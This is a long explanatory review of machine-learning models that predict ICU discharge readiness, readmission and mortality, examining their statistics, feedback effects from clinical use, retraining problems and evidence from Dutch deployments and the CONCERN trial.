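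The model and the physicians agreed on 1,679 of 1,986 patient-days (84.5%), which the study presents as high concordance. But physicians did not discharge the patient on 1,777 of those days, so a rule that always answered "no discharge" would have agreed with them more often (89.5%).

Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, is 0.28 when calculated from the table, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model identified 89 of the 209 discharges (43%), and physicians discharged the patient on 89 of the 276 days when it predicted readiness (32%).

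A model that often disagrees with physicians can still be useful, since one that copied them exactly would give them no new information. Its usefulness depends on who was right when they disagreed and how reliable its probabilities are.

Wu and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.254, which is too high for the good calibration they describe. Predicting 50% for every patient would score slightly better, at 0.25, because each prediction is off by 0.5 and the Brier score averages the squared errors. A well-calibrated model can't score worse than 0.25 on average, because patients with a predicted probability p contribute an average of p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 0.5.

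At a cut-off of 0.90, the model had a sensitivity of 0.70, a specificity of 0.871 and a positive predictive value of 0.21. These figures imply that the outcome occurred in just under 5% of predictions, and a constant forecast at that rate would have a Brier score of about 0.045. When the model gave a chance of at least 90%, it was right about one time in five. Some of the other predictions may have been early rather than wrong, because a patient can be ready for hours before leaving. Even so, the output is not reliable as a probability. The study also reports a calibration slope of 0.90, which would be good, but this is hard to reconcile with the positive predictive value unless one of the two comes from a different set of predictions or contains an error.

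The team then read the charts for 307 patient-days on which the model and the physicians disagreed. They judged that the patient was medically ready on 193 of them (63%), usually because the patient left later that day. On another 61 (20%), the patient had a clinical reason to stay, such as a pending endoscopy, a new fever or confusion. They attributed 28 (9%) to the physicians' "comfort zone". These included seven patients who had come off a ventilator less than a day earlier, and four with abnormal laboratory results such as a sodium below 120, which many doctors would call a good reason to wait.

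In the remaining 25 cases (8%), the most worrying, the model had classed patients as ready while they were on high-level oxygen support, continuous dialysis or drugs to raise their blood pressure. Wu and colleagues call these data collection errors. That is plausible, because ventilation and dialysis were the model's two most important inputs, and it probably would not have classed these patients as ready if it had received the data. A bed manager who looked only at a list of predicted departures would miss a mistake that a doctor at the bedside would notice at once.

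The 63% also needs some care, because the article's description of the 307 days doesn't match its own table. It describes them as days when the model predicted readiness and the physicians held back, but the table contains only 187 such days. The 307 is the total for disagreements in both directions. On at least six of the 193 "ready" days, and possibly many more, the physicians discharged the patient and the model predicted that the patient was not ready.

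Readmission or death within 72 hours was more common when physicians discharged a patient whom the model had classed as not ready than when the model supported the discharge. The relative risk was 2.32 (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 4.9). The paper also gives 2.23 with the same interval in its results section and describes a sevenfold difference in its discussion, but only 2.32 lies in the middle of the interval on the logarithmic scale used for such ratios. The 2020 group had just 30 of these events, so the true figure could be anywhere from almost no difference to nearly fivefold. The result still favors the model, and it suggests that the model detected a risk that the physicians missed or chose to accept.

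Acting on every such warning would have held back more than half of the morning discharges, because the model's predictions conflicted with 120 of the 209.

The model also flagged patients as ready before the physicians did, by 5 hours at a cut-off of 0.90 and by 9 hours at 0.85. Part of this lead arises because the model runs every hour, while the physicians decide at 08:30. If a patient becomes ready at 02:00, the model can be six and a half hours ahead even if a doctor at the bedside would have reached the same conclusion immediately. Lowering the cut-off lengthens the lead but also increases false alarms. Early notice is still useful even if doctors learn nothing from it, because the hospital can start looking for a ward bed before the morning round.

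### Does the predicted risk rise when the patient gets worse?

Test data contain few patients with the most extreme values, so a model can have a good AUROC and still respond badly to such patients. Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) tested for this with artificial patient records in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*. They trained mortality models on the standard MIMIC-III benchmark, then took the records of a few survivors with healthy vital signs and made those vital signs worse. If a vital sign stayed in a dangerous range, they labelled the case as a death and checked whether each model's predicted risk crossed its alert cut-off.

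They produced 177,507 cases this way. The table shows the share of these cases that three of the models flagged correctly. The channel-wise LSTM is a neural network that processes each variable separately before combining them.

| Model | One vital sign in a dangerous range | Six vital signs in a dangerous range |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 37.7% | 6.2% |
| LSTM | 37.8% | 45.7% |
| Channel-wise LSTM | 22.4% | 69.3% |

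Logistic regression did worst when all six vital signs were abnormal at once. With all six set dangerously high, it predicted a lower risk than for the healthy patient in every case. This happens because the formula gives each input a single weight, although very low and very high blood pressure are both dangerous. When a whole 48-hour series shifts upwards, its minimum, mean and maximum rise together, so the predicted risk can only rise or only fall.

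Of the neural networks, only the LSTM and a later transformer model learned a U-shaped risk, and they did so only for systolic blood pressure. The networks' predictions also varied erratically with Glasgow Coma Scale scores. For an alert, talking patient with no motor response, the channel-wise LSTM predicted a 1% risk of death, but it predicted 58% for a patient with the same eye and speech scores and a somewhat better motor response. Training the models with extra or more heavily weighted examples of death did not solve the problem.

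For a smaller test, Pias and colleagues built twelve cases of patients who got worse over the 48 hours. Two doctors confirmed that each case should have a high predicted risk. The three models flagged the patient in 16 of their 36 predictions, or 44%.

This figure does not estimate how many deteriorating patients a hospital's model would miss, because the team was looking for cases that are hard to classify. It generated the twelve cases by following the LSTM's gradients from a healthy record towards the decision boundary. The LSTM's average predicted risk for the cases it detected was 0.22 or 0.23, barely over the cut-off of 0.22. It might have detected many more if the patients had been slightly sicker.

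A different weakness of the larger test is that nobody observed its deaths. The two doctors reviewed only 18 of the 177,507 cases, and the rest were labelled as deaths because medical references list their values as dangerous. Patients can survive dangerous values. Staff can correct a low blood sugar within minutes, for example, and most real patients who had one may have gone home. Many of the invented patients are also physiologically odd, such as one who hardly breathes for two days but keeps a normal oxygen level. By the study's own measure, the cases with several abnormal vital signs are almost three times as far from the training data as the ordinary test patients.

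Despite these objections, the error is still in the wrong direction. A patient with six dangerously abnormal vital signs should not have a lower predicted risk than the same patient in good health, whatever the correct risk is. A benchmark score did not reveal this fault.

### What the reviews found

Two recent reviews collected the published scores for readmission and length of stay, and the sepsis review did the same for a third group of models.

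| Review | Studies | Pooled AUROC | Tested on outside data | Reported calibration | High risk of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koumantakis and colleagues, readmission | 24 | 0.78 | Rarely | – | "Substantial" |
| Zepeda-Lugo and colleagues, length of stay | 33 | 0.90 | 3 | 3 | 25 |
| *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, sepsis | 75 | – | 27 | 38 | 45 |

A high risk of bias means the reviewers found flaws in a study's analysis, or in how it chose its patients, inputs or outcome, that could make the score misleading. In the length-of-stay review, most of the flaws were in the studies' analyses.

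The pooled score of 0.90 for length of stay has a narrow confidence interval (0.889 to 0.912), but Zepeda-Lugo and colleagues could use only ten of the 33 studies, because the others didn't report enough to calculate the uncertainty. They took the best model from each of the ten, and they say the result is best read as an upper bound. The score is also little help to a bed manager who needs to estimate the number of days. One model in the review that used first-day data from MIMIC-III explained less than 4% of the variation in ICU stay.

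For readmission, Koumantakis and colleagues found a mean AUROC of 0.92 in studies of patients with one disease, well above the overall 0.78. They think narrower groups are easier to predict because the patients are more alike. That is possible, but similar patients are usually harder to rank, as the Dutch model showed when heart-surgery patients were excluded. Small datasets and overfitting could also explain the higher scores. This is difficult to check because only three of the 24 studies in the review shared their code and only two used data from outside the United States. The few external tests gave lower scores. Koumantakis and colleagues rate the overall quality of the evidence as poor.

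The ten mortality studies that Pradhan and colleagues reviewed show a milder form of this. AUROCs were higher in single-centre studies than in multicentre ones, and the reviewers could not combine the calibration results because the studies reported them too differently.

### Models against clinicians' own predictions

Most studies compare a new model with an older score, but a hospital needs to know whether the model predicts better than its doctors and nurses do.

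There is little direct evidence for ICU readmission. *Man vs. machine* (2019), a conference abstract from the University of Chicago, reports that a model was more accurate than clinicians' intuition across 937 ICU discharges. Such comparisons need a strong comparator, and a simple score may not outperform one. In *Clinicians can independently predict 30-day hospital readmissions*, which followed 359 patients leaving a general medical service, the AUROC was 0.689 for senior doctors, 0.641 for residents, 0.628 for nurses and 0.620 for a points score called LACE.

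Clinicians seem to overestimate risk. In *PREMIUMS*, Depauw, Bogaert and colleagues (2022) asked ICU staff at a Belgian university hospital to predict, within 24 hours of each admission, whether the patient would die. Across 602 patients, the average estimate for death in the ICU was 15.1%, and 8.5% died there. For death in hospital, the average estimate was 19.9%, and 14.1% died. Senior doctors in the LACE study gave an average readmission risk of 31% to patients who were not readmitted.

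Small comparisons can look more decisive than they are. In *A comparison of machine learning models versus clinical evaluation for mortality prediction*, a model tested on 100 patients with sepsis had a sensitivity of 0.92 for death within 31 days, against 0.72 for internal medicine physicians, at a similar specificity. The physicians' confidence intervals for sensitivity and specificity are both as narrow as if each measure used all 100 patients, but sensitivity depends only on the patients who died and specificity only on those who survived, so the real uncertainty must be larger.

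The Toronto study by Verma and colleagues is the most informative, although its patients were on general wards. Each weekday, a research assistant asked doctors and nurses which of their patients were likely to die or need intensive care during the hospital stay. They made 3,374 predictions for 960 admissions, and in 61 of those admissions the patient died or needed intensive care.

The model's AUROC was 0.77 and the clinicians' was 0.64, but this comparison favours the model because it gave a graded score, while the clinicians could answer only yes or no. If the model's output is also reduced to yes or no at its alert cut-off, its AUROC would be roughly 0.61, based on the published figures. The two had nearly equal F1 scores, which combine sensitivity with positive predictive value, at 0.32 and 0.33. The model was better than the clinicians at predicting transfers to intensive care, but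 not at predicting deaths.

The model's predictions matched the clinician's 92% of the time, but as in Cleveland, most of the matches were for patients predicted not to get worse. At least one of the two classified about 88 patients as high risk, but both did so for only 11.

| Who considered the patient high risk | Died or went to intensive care |
|---|---|
| Both | 60% |
| Model only | 35% |
| Clinician only | 27% |
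| Neither | 4% |

The model and the clinicians mostly identified different patients. On their own, the clinicians identified 33% of those who died or went to intensive care, and the model identified 25%. Flagging every patient that either considered high risk raised the share identified to 49%, and a third of the flags were still correct, close to the limit staff had asked for. Verma and colleagues calculated the combined result afterwards, from predictions the clinicians had made without seeing the model's. A nurse who knows the model rated a patient low risk might not raise the same concern.

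## What happens when a prediction changes the care it predicts?

In regular use, unlike in the Toronto study, staff see the model's prediction and may treat the patient differently because of it. This may change the outcome, which makes it hard to tell whether the prediction was right.

A doctor deciding whether to discharge a patient needs to know the risk of death or readmission if the patient leaves today and the risk if the patient stays. A model trained on past records may not provide this, because it estimates how often similar patients died or were readmitted under the care they received.

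### Treatment that hides risk

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described a pneumonia model that had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so doctors had sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment brought their death rate below that of other patients. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) cites this as an example of a model that may lack important context.

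The model's predictions were correct for patients who received that treatment. But if a hospital had used them to decide who could go home, it would have sent home patients with asthma without the treatment that had kept earlier patients alive. A test on stored data would not have revealed the danger, because the patients with asthma in that data had also received the extra care.

Many models may have this problem to some degree. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues point out in *The Risks of Risk Assessment* that most prediction models learn from data that include patients who had already received the treatment in question.

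A high risk of death also doesn't show how much a treatment would help. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give the example of ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Of two patients with the same high risk, ECMO may be futile for one with end-stage heart failure who can't have a transplant, but it might save one who has already had a transplant.

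### Readmission is recorded only for patients who left

A readmission model can be trained only on patients whom a doctor chose to discharge, whereas a mortality model can be trained on every patient in the unit. The readmission model will still return a probability for a patient on a ventilator, because its formula accepts any values, but that probability is an extrapolation if no similar patient in the training data left the unit.

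To use the model for patients who are still in the unit, a hospital has to assume that doctors have discharged some patients with similar recorded data. It also has to assume that, among patients with the same recorded data, those who left and those who stayed had the same risk of returning if discharged. Finally, discharge must mean the same thing as in the training data, since a patient who moves to a ward with few nurses may do worse than one who moves to a step-down unit.

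The second assumption is the hardest to defend, because doctors notice things that nobody records. Suppose 100 patients have identical recorded data. Doctors discharge 60 of them, and three return (5%). They keep the other 40 because of a weak cough or slight confusion that wasn't recorded. If they had discharged them too, ten would have returned (25%). The model gives all 100 patients a 5% risk of returning, which is correct for the 60 who left but only a fifth of the risk for the other 40 if discharged.

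Testing the model on stored data wouldn't reveal this error either, because the 40 patients' readmission labels apply only to the later day when they left. The evidence therefore better supports using a readmission model as a second opinion on patients whom doctors already plan to discharge than using it to find patients who could leave sooner.

### Predictions that come true because staff act on them

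A model can harm patients and still have a good AUROC. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows how this could happen at a cancer centre that wants to spare more dying patients the side effects of radiotherapy. The centre uses a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only patients with slow-growing tumours because their prognosis is better. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who would have benefited go untreated and die sooner. This increases the difference in survival between the two groups, and the AUROC rises.

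The same could happen in intensive care. Suppose a unit treats 200 patients with severe brain injuries, half of whom have a clinical sign that predicts death. Under full treatment, 60 of the 100 patients with the sign die and 20 of the 100 without it die, so a well-calibrated model predicts risks of 60% and 20% for the two groups. The hospital then changes the care of everyone whose predicted risk is above 50%.

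| Care of the 100 high-risk patients | Deaths among them | Deaths among the 100 low-risk patients | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full treatment, as before | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |
| Doctors limit treatment | 95 | 20 | 0.88 |
| Doctors add an effective treatment | 30 | 20 | 0.57 |

The AUROC rises when doctors limit treatment and 35 more patients die, and it falls when they add an effective treatment and 30 fewer die. A hospital that judged the model by its AUROC would therefore keep the harmful policy and drop the beneficial one.

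In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, some harmful policies raised the AUROC by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects. But the AUROC can also rise when a policy helps patients. If a hospital introduces a scarce treatment and gives it to patients with a good prognosis, their survival improves and the AUROC rises. To interpret a change in AUROC, a hospital has to know whose treatment changed and how it treated those patients before.

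Checking calibration would reveal both changes in the example, because the model still predicts 60% when the actual death rate is 95% or 30%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose a model is well calibrated on past data and remains so after doctors start using it to choose treatments. Then, for each type of patient, either the treatment hasn't changed or the change hasn't affected the outcome. They conclude that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions.

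That conclusion seems too strong for discharge decisions. If a model helps doctors discharge patients a day earlier without changing their risk of readmission, it stays well calibrated and the hospital frees a bed. The proof also assumes a single yes-or-no input and a past policy of treating either everyone or no one. With many inputs, patients with the same predicted risk can differ, so harm to some could cancel benefit to others and leave calibration unchanged. Still, the result shows that calibration can worsen because care has improved, so worse calibration isn't always a fault in the model.

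### Treatment limitation in intensive care

Self-fulfilling predictions are a particular concern in intensive care because many deaths there follow a decision to limit treatment. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) separates predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If doctors withdraw a ventilator because of a high predicted risk of death and the patient dies, the record looks the same whether the patient would otherwise have survived or would have died a few days later anyway.

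Doctors' judgements can also be self-fulfilling. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) points out that if doctors consider a treatment futile and withdraw it, the patient's death seems to prove them right. A model could make the problem worse by learning from the outcomes of decisions it has influenced, especially if many hospitals use it.

The evidence from intensive care is indirect. For example, Nyambod and colleagues found excess deaths among patients on early comfort care, but this doesn't show whether the decision to give that care caused the deaths.

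The coma score, mechanical ventilation and age were among the most important inputs to Cheng and colleagues' model for severe neurological illness. They note that impaired consciousness, age and early organ support can also influence decisions to limit treatment, so the model may partly predict those decisions. Most patients the model classed as high risk survived, so Cheng and colleagues rule out using it alone as a reason to limit or withdraw treatment.

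These findings come from stored records, where no model's output had influenced care. They suggest that self-fulfilling predictions could occur in intensive care, but they don't show how often using a model has led to a death.

### When prevention makes a good model look wrong

A model can also seem to fail because staff prevented the outcome it predicted. In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (2019), Lenert, Matheny and Walsh argue that the better a model works and the more effective the treatment it prompts, the faster the model will appear to get worse.

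Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis. Staff respond to a warning with fluids and a steroid, and the patient's blood pressure stays normal. The record then shows a high predicted risk and no event, which looks like a false alarm. If this happens often, staff may stop trusting the model, or the hospital may switch it off.

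When few of the predicted events occur, recording how often staff act on the warnings helps show whether treatment prevented the events or the model overestimated the risk. If staff ignore nearly all the warnings, the model is probably overestimating. If they act on most of them, the treatment may be working, but this doesn't prove it, because the same pattern would appear if staff acted on many false alarms.

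### Retraining on affected records

When a model's accuracy declines, the usual remedy is to retrain it on recent patients, but its earlier predictions may already have affected their outcomes. In an invented example by Balcarcel and colleagues, a model predicts that a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure has a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO only when the predicted chance is above 10%, so the patient doesn't receive it and dies. After several years of such decisions, the retrained model predicts a 0% chance for similar patients. Its predictions also wouldn't reflect any improvement in ECMO, because none of these patients receive it.

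Adam and colleagues simulated this type of feedback with 31,269 ICU stays from MIMIC-IV, about 10% of which ended in death. They assumed that if the model wrongly predicted death and the doctor trusted it, the patient received palliative care and died. They changed those patients' labels from "survived" to "died", retrained the model and repeated the process. Each time, they reset the cut-off so that the model would flag 20% of the recorded survivors.

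With logistic regression, the AUROC stayed stable while the share of true survivors that the model flagged kept rising. For example, in a group of 1,000 patients, 900 would survive. The model flags 180 of those 900 (20%), and all 180 become recorded deaths. To flag 20% of the 720 remaining recorded survivors, the hospital has to lower the cut-off until it includes another 144. The model now flags 324 of the 900 patients who would survive (36%), although it still ranks everyone in the same order. In the simulation, the rise was slower because the original, correctly labelled data stayed in the training set.

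Retraining on only the latest year's patients was one of the worst methods, although it had adapted fastest to the new record system in the study by Nestor and colleagues. With random forests, the AUROC also fell, and a model retrained on the affected records did worse than one that was never updated.

Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis. In the example above, if doctors fully trusted the model, deaths in the first round would rise from 100 to 280, which any hospital would notice. When Adam and colleagues assumed instead that doctors sometimes relied on their own judgement, false alarms increased more slowly.

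In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated the opposite effect, in which correct warnings lead staff to prevent deaths. A patient with dangerous measurements then enters the training data as a survivor. The researchers used 130,000 ICU admissions from MIMIC-IV and the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, and always set the cut-off to identify 90% of deaths.

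They first assumed that only 5% of correct warnings prevented a death. After one retraining on MIMIC-IV data, the mortality model's AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.82 if warnings prevented no deaths. Its specificity was 0.27 instead of 0.44, so it would raise 730 false alarms per 1,000 survivors instead of 560. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk. As in the asthma example, a patient may now seem safe only because staff used to respond to the model's warnings.

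These losses are large for so few changed labels, and another assumption may explain part of them. The simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly classed as low risk would die from neglect. If a tenth of all patients die, this adds about four deaths per 1,000 patients, while the warnings prevent four or five. Deaths among patients with low scores reduce specificity especially sharply, because the cut-off has to fall a long way to identify them. Vaid and colleagues report that retraining harms the model's performance even with little or no neglect, but their main figures include neglect.

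One model can also affect the training data for another. In the Mount Sinai data, 404 of 1,074 deaths followed an acute kidney injury within 72 hours. If half of the correct warnings from a kidney injury model had prevented the injury, 185 of these deaths would not have occurred. A mortality model trained on records changed to reflect this scenario had a specificity of 0.54 instead of 0.63, while its AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83.

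*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023) reports that mortality models lost 9% to 39% of their specificity after one retraining. It concludes that no updating method seems to work in every case. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), the study's researchers advise developers to simulate their updating method at each hospital before using it.

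In both simulations, the researchers chose how doctors would respond instead of observing it. In a real hospital, some warnings probably prevent deaths, some lead doctors to give up on patients too early, and many change nothing. The simulations show that retraining can go wrong even when staff use a model as intended, but a hospital can't use them to estimate its own losses.

### Remedies and their costs

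Most other remedies depend on recording whether staff saw a prediction and what they did because of it. This takes work, and it is often unclear whether the prediction changed what staff did. A doctor who sees a high predicted risk and orders a scan may have planned the scan anyway. Vaid and colleagues think hospitals would have to stop using their models until they had better ways to deliver and track predictions.

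With such a record, a team can leave affected patients out of the training data. When Adam and colleagues removed every patient whom the model had flagged, the retrained models came closest to those trained without any false labels. But this removes most of the high-risk patients, whose data are the most useful for training. Vaid and colleagues found that neither removing patients nor adding an input for earlier predictions fully restored performance. Models given the extra input relied on it too much and did worse on later patients. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving affected outcomes less weight instead, which keeps more of the data but also more bias.

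One simple way to check a model is to look only at patients who did not receive preventive treatment, since treatment did not alter their outcomes (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024, *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*). But staff are more likely to treat patients with a high predicted risk, so the untreated group consists mostly of patients with low scores.

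A causal model is designed to estimate the risk under each option. For a discharge, it would predict the risk of death or readmission if the patient left today and if the patient stayed another day. Researchers can train it on data from a randomised trial, in which chance decides who receives which treatment. If they use ordinary records, they have to assume that the data include every important reason why doctors treated patients differently. In the example of the 100 patients with identical records, a causal model would make the same mistake as a standard one, because neither model's inputs include the weak cough or the confusion.

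A hospital can avoid this assumption by running a trial that randomly chooses which caregivers see the model's score, as van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend. Comparing outcomes between the two groups' patients shows whether using the model helps. Patients whose caregivers saw no score also provide data for retraining that is nearly unaffected by the model, although those caregivers may have learned from scores they saw earlier.

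Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. Hiding the score for a few patients is cheaper but slow. If a unit discharges 1,000 patients a year and hides the score for a tenth of them, a readmission rate of 7% would mean seven readmissions a year among patients with hidden scores. Recording 100 of these readmissions would take about 14 years, or 17 months if ten such units pooled their data.

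Withholding the score also raises an ethical problem if the model is known to help, but if its benefit is unproven, patients without a score aren't denied anything known to help them. Adam and colleagues object to a different kind of randomisation, in which the model's decisions are partly random. They expect clinicians to lose trust if two similar patients receive different predictions, but hiding a score doesn't cause predictions to differ in this way.

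Some uses don't need a causal model. A bed manager who wants to know how many patients will leave tomorrow needs an accurate forecast under current practice. The forecast can still influence care if the manager uses it to press doctors to discharge patients earlier.

### A test of causal readmission models

*Mitigating Clinical Confounding in AI Models* (Remoundou, Koumantakis and Roussaki, July 2026) compared standard readmission models with versions that included a causal estimate. It used data on 53,639 ICU patients from MIMIC-IV, of whom 6,162 (11.5%) returned to intensive care within 30 days. Patients who returned had spent longer in the unit the first time. This is more likely to be because sicker patients stay longer than because long stays are harmful.

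To separate the two, Remoundou and colleagues used a causal forest, a set of decision trees that estimates how a treatment's effect varies between patients. They treated length of stay as the treatment and estimated that a longer stay reduced the risk of readmission by 3.8 percentage points on average. They then added each patient's estimated effect as an input to a gradient boosting model and an LSTM.

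| Model | AUROC, standard | AUROC, with causal input | Brier score, standard | Brier score, with causal input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.652 | 0.691 | 0.195 | 0.245 |
| LSTM | 0.734 | 0.736 | 0.200 | 0.194 |

Adding the causal input helped the weaker model rank patients by risk but hardly changed the better model's ranking. All four Brier scores are poor, since predicting 11.5% for every patient would score about 0.10, roughly half the error of the best model. The predicted probabilities differed from the observed rates by 31 to 38 percentage points on average, so a doctor could not use them as estimates of a patient's risk.

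It is also unclear whether the causal input helped gradient boosting find more readmissions. In the results table, its sensitivity rose from 41% to 47%. But in the text, correctly flagged readmissions fell from 4.72% to 3.39% of all patients, which implies that sensitivity fell to about 30%.

A more serious problem is that causal forests give valid estimates from ordinary records only if the data include all the important common causes of the treatment and the outcome. Remoundou and colleagues also ran an algorithm that searches for signs of hidden causes, and it found them between length of stay and readmission, which undermines their causal estimate of 3.8 points. They describe the estimate as a hypothesis in their limitations section, yet conclude that longer stays actively reduce readmission. The article also doesn't specify how much longer a patient would have to stay.

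The estimate excludes patients who died in hospital or within 30 days of discharge, so it ignores deaths that an extra day might have prevented. A hospital could not identify these patients in advance. The number of diagnoses, one of the inputs, may also leak later information. It appears to come from codes assigned after the hospital stay, so it may include complications from the readmission itself.

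The comparison therefore doesn't show that causal models lead to better discharge decisions. Delays in finding a ward bed could provide better evidence about the effect of an extra day in intensive care. Some patients stay longer only because the ward is full, and comparing them with similar patients who left on time would remove much of the difference in illness. Researchers would still have to account for the worse care that patients might receive if they move to the wards when these are full.

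## What have deployments and trials found?

Few ICUs have compared patients' outcomes with and without a model's predictions. Doctors in the Netherlands have used a readmission model at the bedside since 2022, but no results on readmissions or deaths seem to have been published. Most of the evidence on whether using predictions affects deaths comes from ordinary wards.

### A readmission model in Dutch hospitals

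Dam and colleagues tested a commercial model called Pacmed Critical in three Dutch hospitals. Doctors at Amsterdam UMC and the software company Pacmed published the original version in 2021. It flagged patients whose predicted risk of readmission or death within seven days was above 6%. At that cut-off it had a sensitivity of 72%, a specificity of 70% and a positive predictive value of 15%, so about six in seven flagged patients had neither outcome.

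The developers also estimated that changing discharge decisions could reduce the risk of return or death by 14%. With 70 returns or deaths per 1,000 discharges, that would be about ten fewer. They projected this from stored records, using changes in patients' predicted risk over time, and did not measure the effect.

Pacmed Critical later received a CE mark, which allows its sale as a medical device in Europe but doesn't mean that a trial has found fewer readmissions. Amsterdam Economic Board's *AI innovation can save lives in ICU* describes the software's launch at Amsterdam UMC in October 2022. The software shows a patient's risk, the main factors behind it and how it has changed over time. Patrick Thoral, an intensive care doctor there, said it was already helping and the team sometimes changed its opinion when the software's prediction differed, but the article gives no figures.

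Two teaching hospitals, Maasstad and OLVG, began using the software in 2023, according to ICT&health's *Santeon project AI in the ICU enters new phase* (2024). Two health insurers then agreed to support its expansion to two more hospitals, Catharina and MST. Skipr's *AI helpt het Catharina Ziekenhuis IC-bedden beter te benutten* reports that Catharina now uses the software and is monitoring its effects closely, but again gives no figures. Dam and colleagues explain that each hospital's version is trained on data from that hospital's patients.

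Pacmed has since shifted from supporting medical decisions to moving patients through the hospital and using beds better, its co-founder writes in *Lessons of 12 years of AI in Dutch Health Care* (Kroese, 2026). One reason given for slow progress is that hospitals benefit financially from better care only indirectly. The evidence of benefit to patients is a single case at Amsterdam UMC, where staff kept a patient with pancreatitis in the ICU for another night because of the software, and the patient needed a breathing tube that night. The case shows how a warning could help, but a fair assessment would also count the patients who stayed another night unnecessarily.

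Leiden University Medical Center has developed a simpler model that sorts patients into five risk groups. In one group, the white blood cell count rises sharply in the 24 hours before planned discharge, and these patients are more than three times as likely as average to return to intensive care. ICT&health's *Explainable AI helps doctors assess safe ICU discharge* (2026) reports that doctors do not yet use the model.

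### The unfinished test of Pacmed Critical

The MIRACLE study was meant to test whether Pacmed Critical predicts better than doctors and whether it changes their decisions. The study began in March 2022 at Amsterdam UMC and Leiden, with a target of 1,500 patients whom the treatment team considered eligible for discharge.

ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Evaluation of Clinical Implementation of Machine Learning Based Decision Support* describes a study with three periods of three to six months each. Doctors work without the decision-support software in the first period, with it in the second and without it again in the third. The third period helps to separate the software's effect from gradual changes in patients or care.

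After the morning handover, the doctor in charge records whether each eligible patient is ready to leave and estimates, as a percentage, the risk of readmission or death within seven days. In the second period, the doctor answers both before and after seeing the software's prediction, so the researchers can count how often it changes a decision.

If a patient is ready for discharge but still in the unit at the end of the day, the doctor also records whether the patient got worse or the ward had no suitable bed. Most databases don't include these reasons, although they affect discharge a great deal. In *Intensive Care Unit Physicians' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Tools*, 47 of 64 Dutch ICU physicians (73%) said bed availability was important in their discharge decisions, and 61 (95%) said readmission was.

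MIRACLE is too small to measure an effect on readmissions. If 7% of patients are normally readmitted or die, a study needs about 10,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 14% relative reduction. At that rate, only about 105 patients in all of MIRACLE would be readmitted or die. Its investigators planned it as a pilot to help them decide whether a larger trial was feasible.

The results have not appeared in the trial registries. The entry reproduced by Syfrah (2022) was last updated in August 2022 and gives June 2023 as the planned end date. It lists the study's status as unknown, but ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists it as still enrolling.

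### The SWIFT score on ward rounds

An older study measured readmissions after a medical ICU at an academic hospital added SWIFT, the discharge score from 2008, to its daily rounds. It compared 1,906 patients discharged before the change with 1,938 discharged afterwards.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Returned within 24 hours | 1.9% | 2.4% |
| Returned within 7 days | 6.5% | 7.4% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, even after adjustment for how ill the patients were. But doctors did change their plan in response to the score for 108 patients, 30% of those whose score they discussed. When the score was high, they tended to keep the patient longer or choose a ward with monitoring.

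The main problem may have been that staff seldom used the score. They discussed it for only a quarter of the high-risk patients, and the 108 changed plans affected fewer than 6% of all discharges. Even if each of those patients had a 15% risk of returning and the new plans removed it, they would have prevented only about 16 returns, lowering the return rate by 0.8 percentage points. The study was too small to detect that reliably. SWIFT also ranks patients' risk poorly, so a better model might have had more effect.

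The study is still more informative about clinical use than most newer work. For example, Wu and colleagues compared their Cleveland Clinic model with physicians' decisions, but that comparison doesn't show what physicians would do with the model's predictions.

### A randomised trial in wards and ICUs

The largest reported effect on deaths comes from a trial of CONCERN, an early-warning system based on nurses' records. In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (2024), Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues randomised 74 units (53 ordinary wards and 21 ICUs) in four American hospitals. The trial ran for a year in each of two health systems, between October 2020 and October 2022. *Nature Medicine* later published the results (Columbia University Irving Medical Center, *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*).

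The model is designed to use how often nurses check a patient and how much they write, because both increase when nurses are worried, sometimes before the vital signs change. Every hour, it turns these patterns into a green, yellow or red icon that the whole care team can see, so a doctor may learn from the icon that the nurses are concerned.

| | Units with the icon | Units without it | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
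|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 33,024 | 27,869 | – |
| Deaths | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78) |
| Unexpected transfers to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.43) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 0.93 (0.86 to 0.99) |

The risk of death was 36% lower with the icon, and the hospitals had not changed their rules for responding to patients who get worse. Cardiac arrests and readmissions did not differ significantly. The study also reports an 11.2% shorter stay, but its ratio of 0.914 and its average stays of 157.9 and 172.7 hours both correspond to a reduction of 8.6%.

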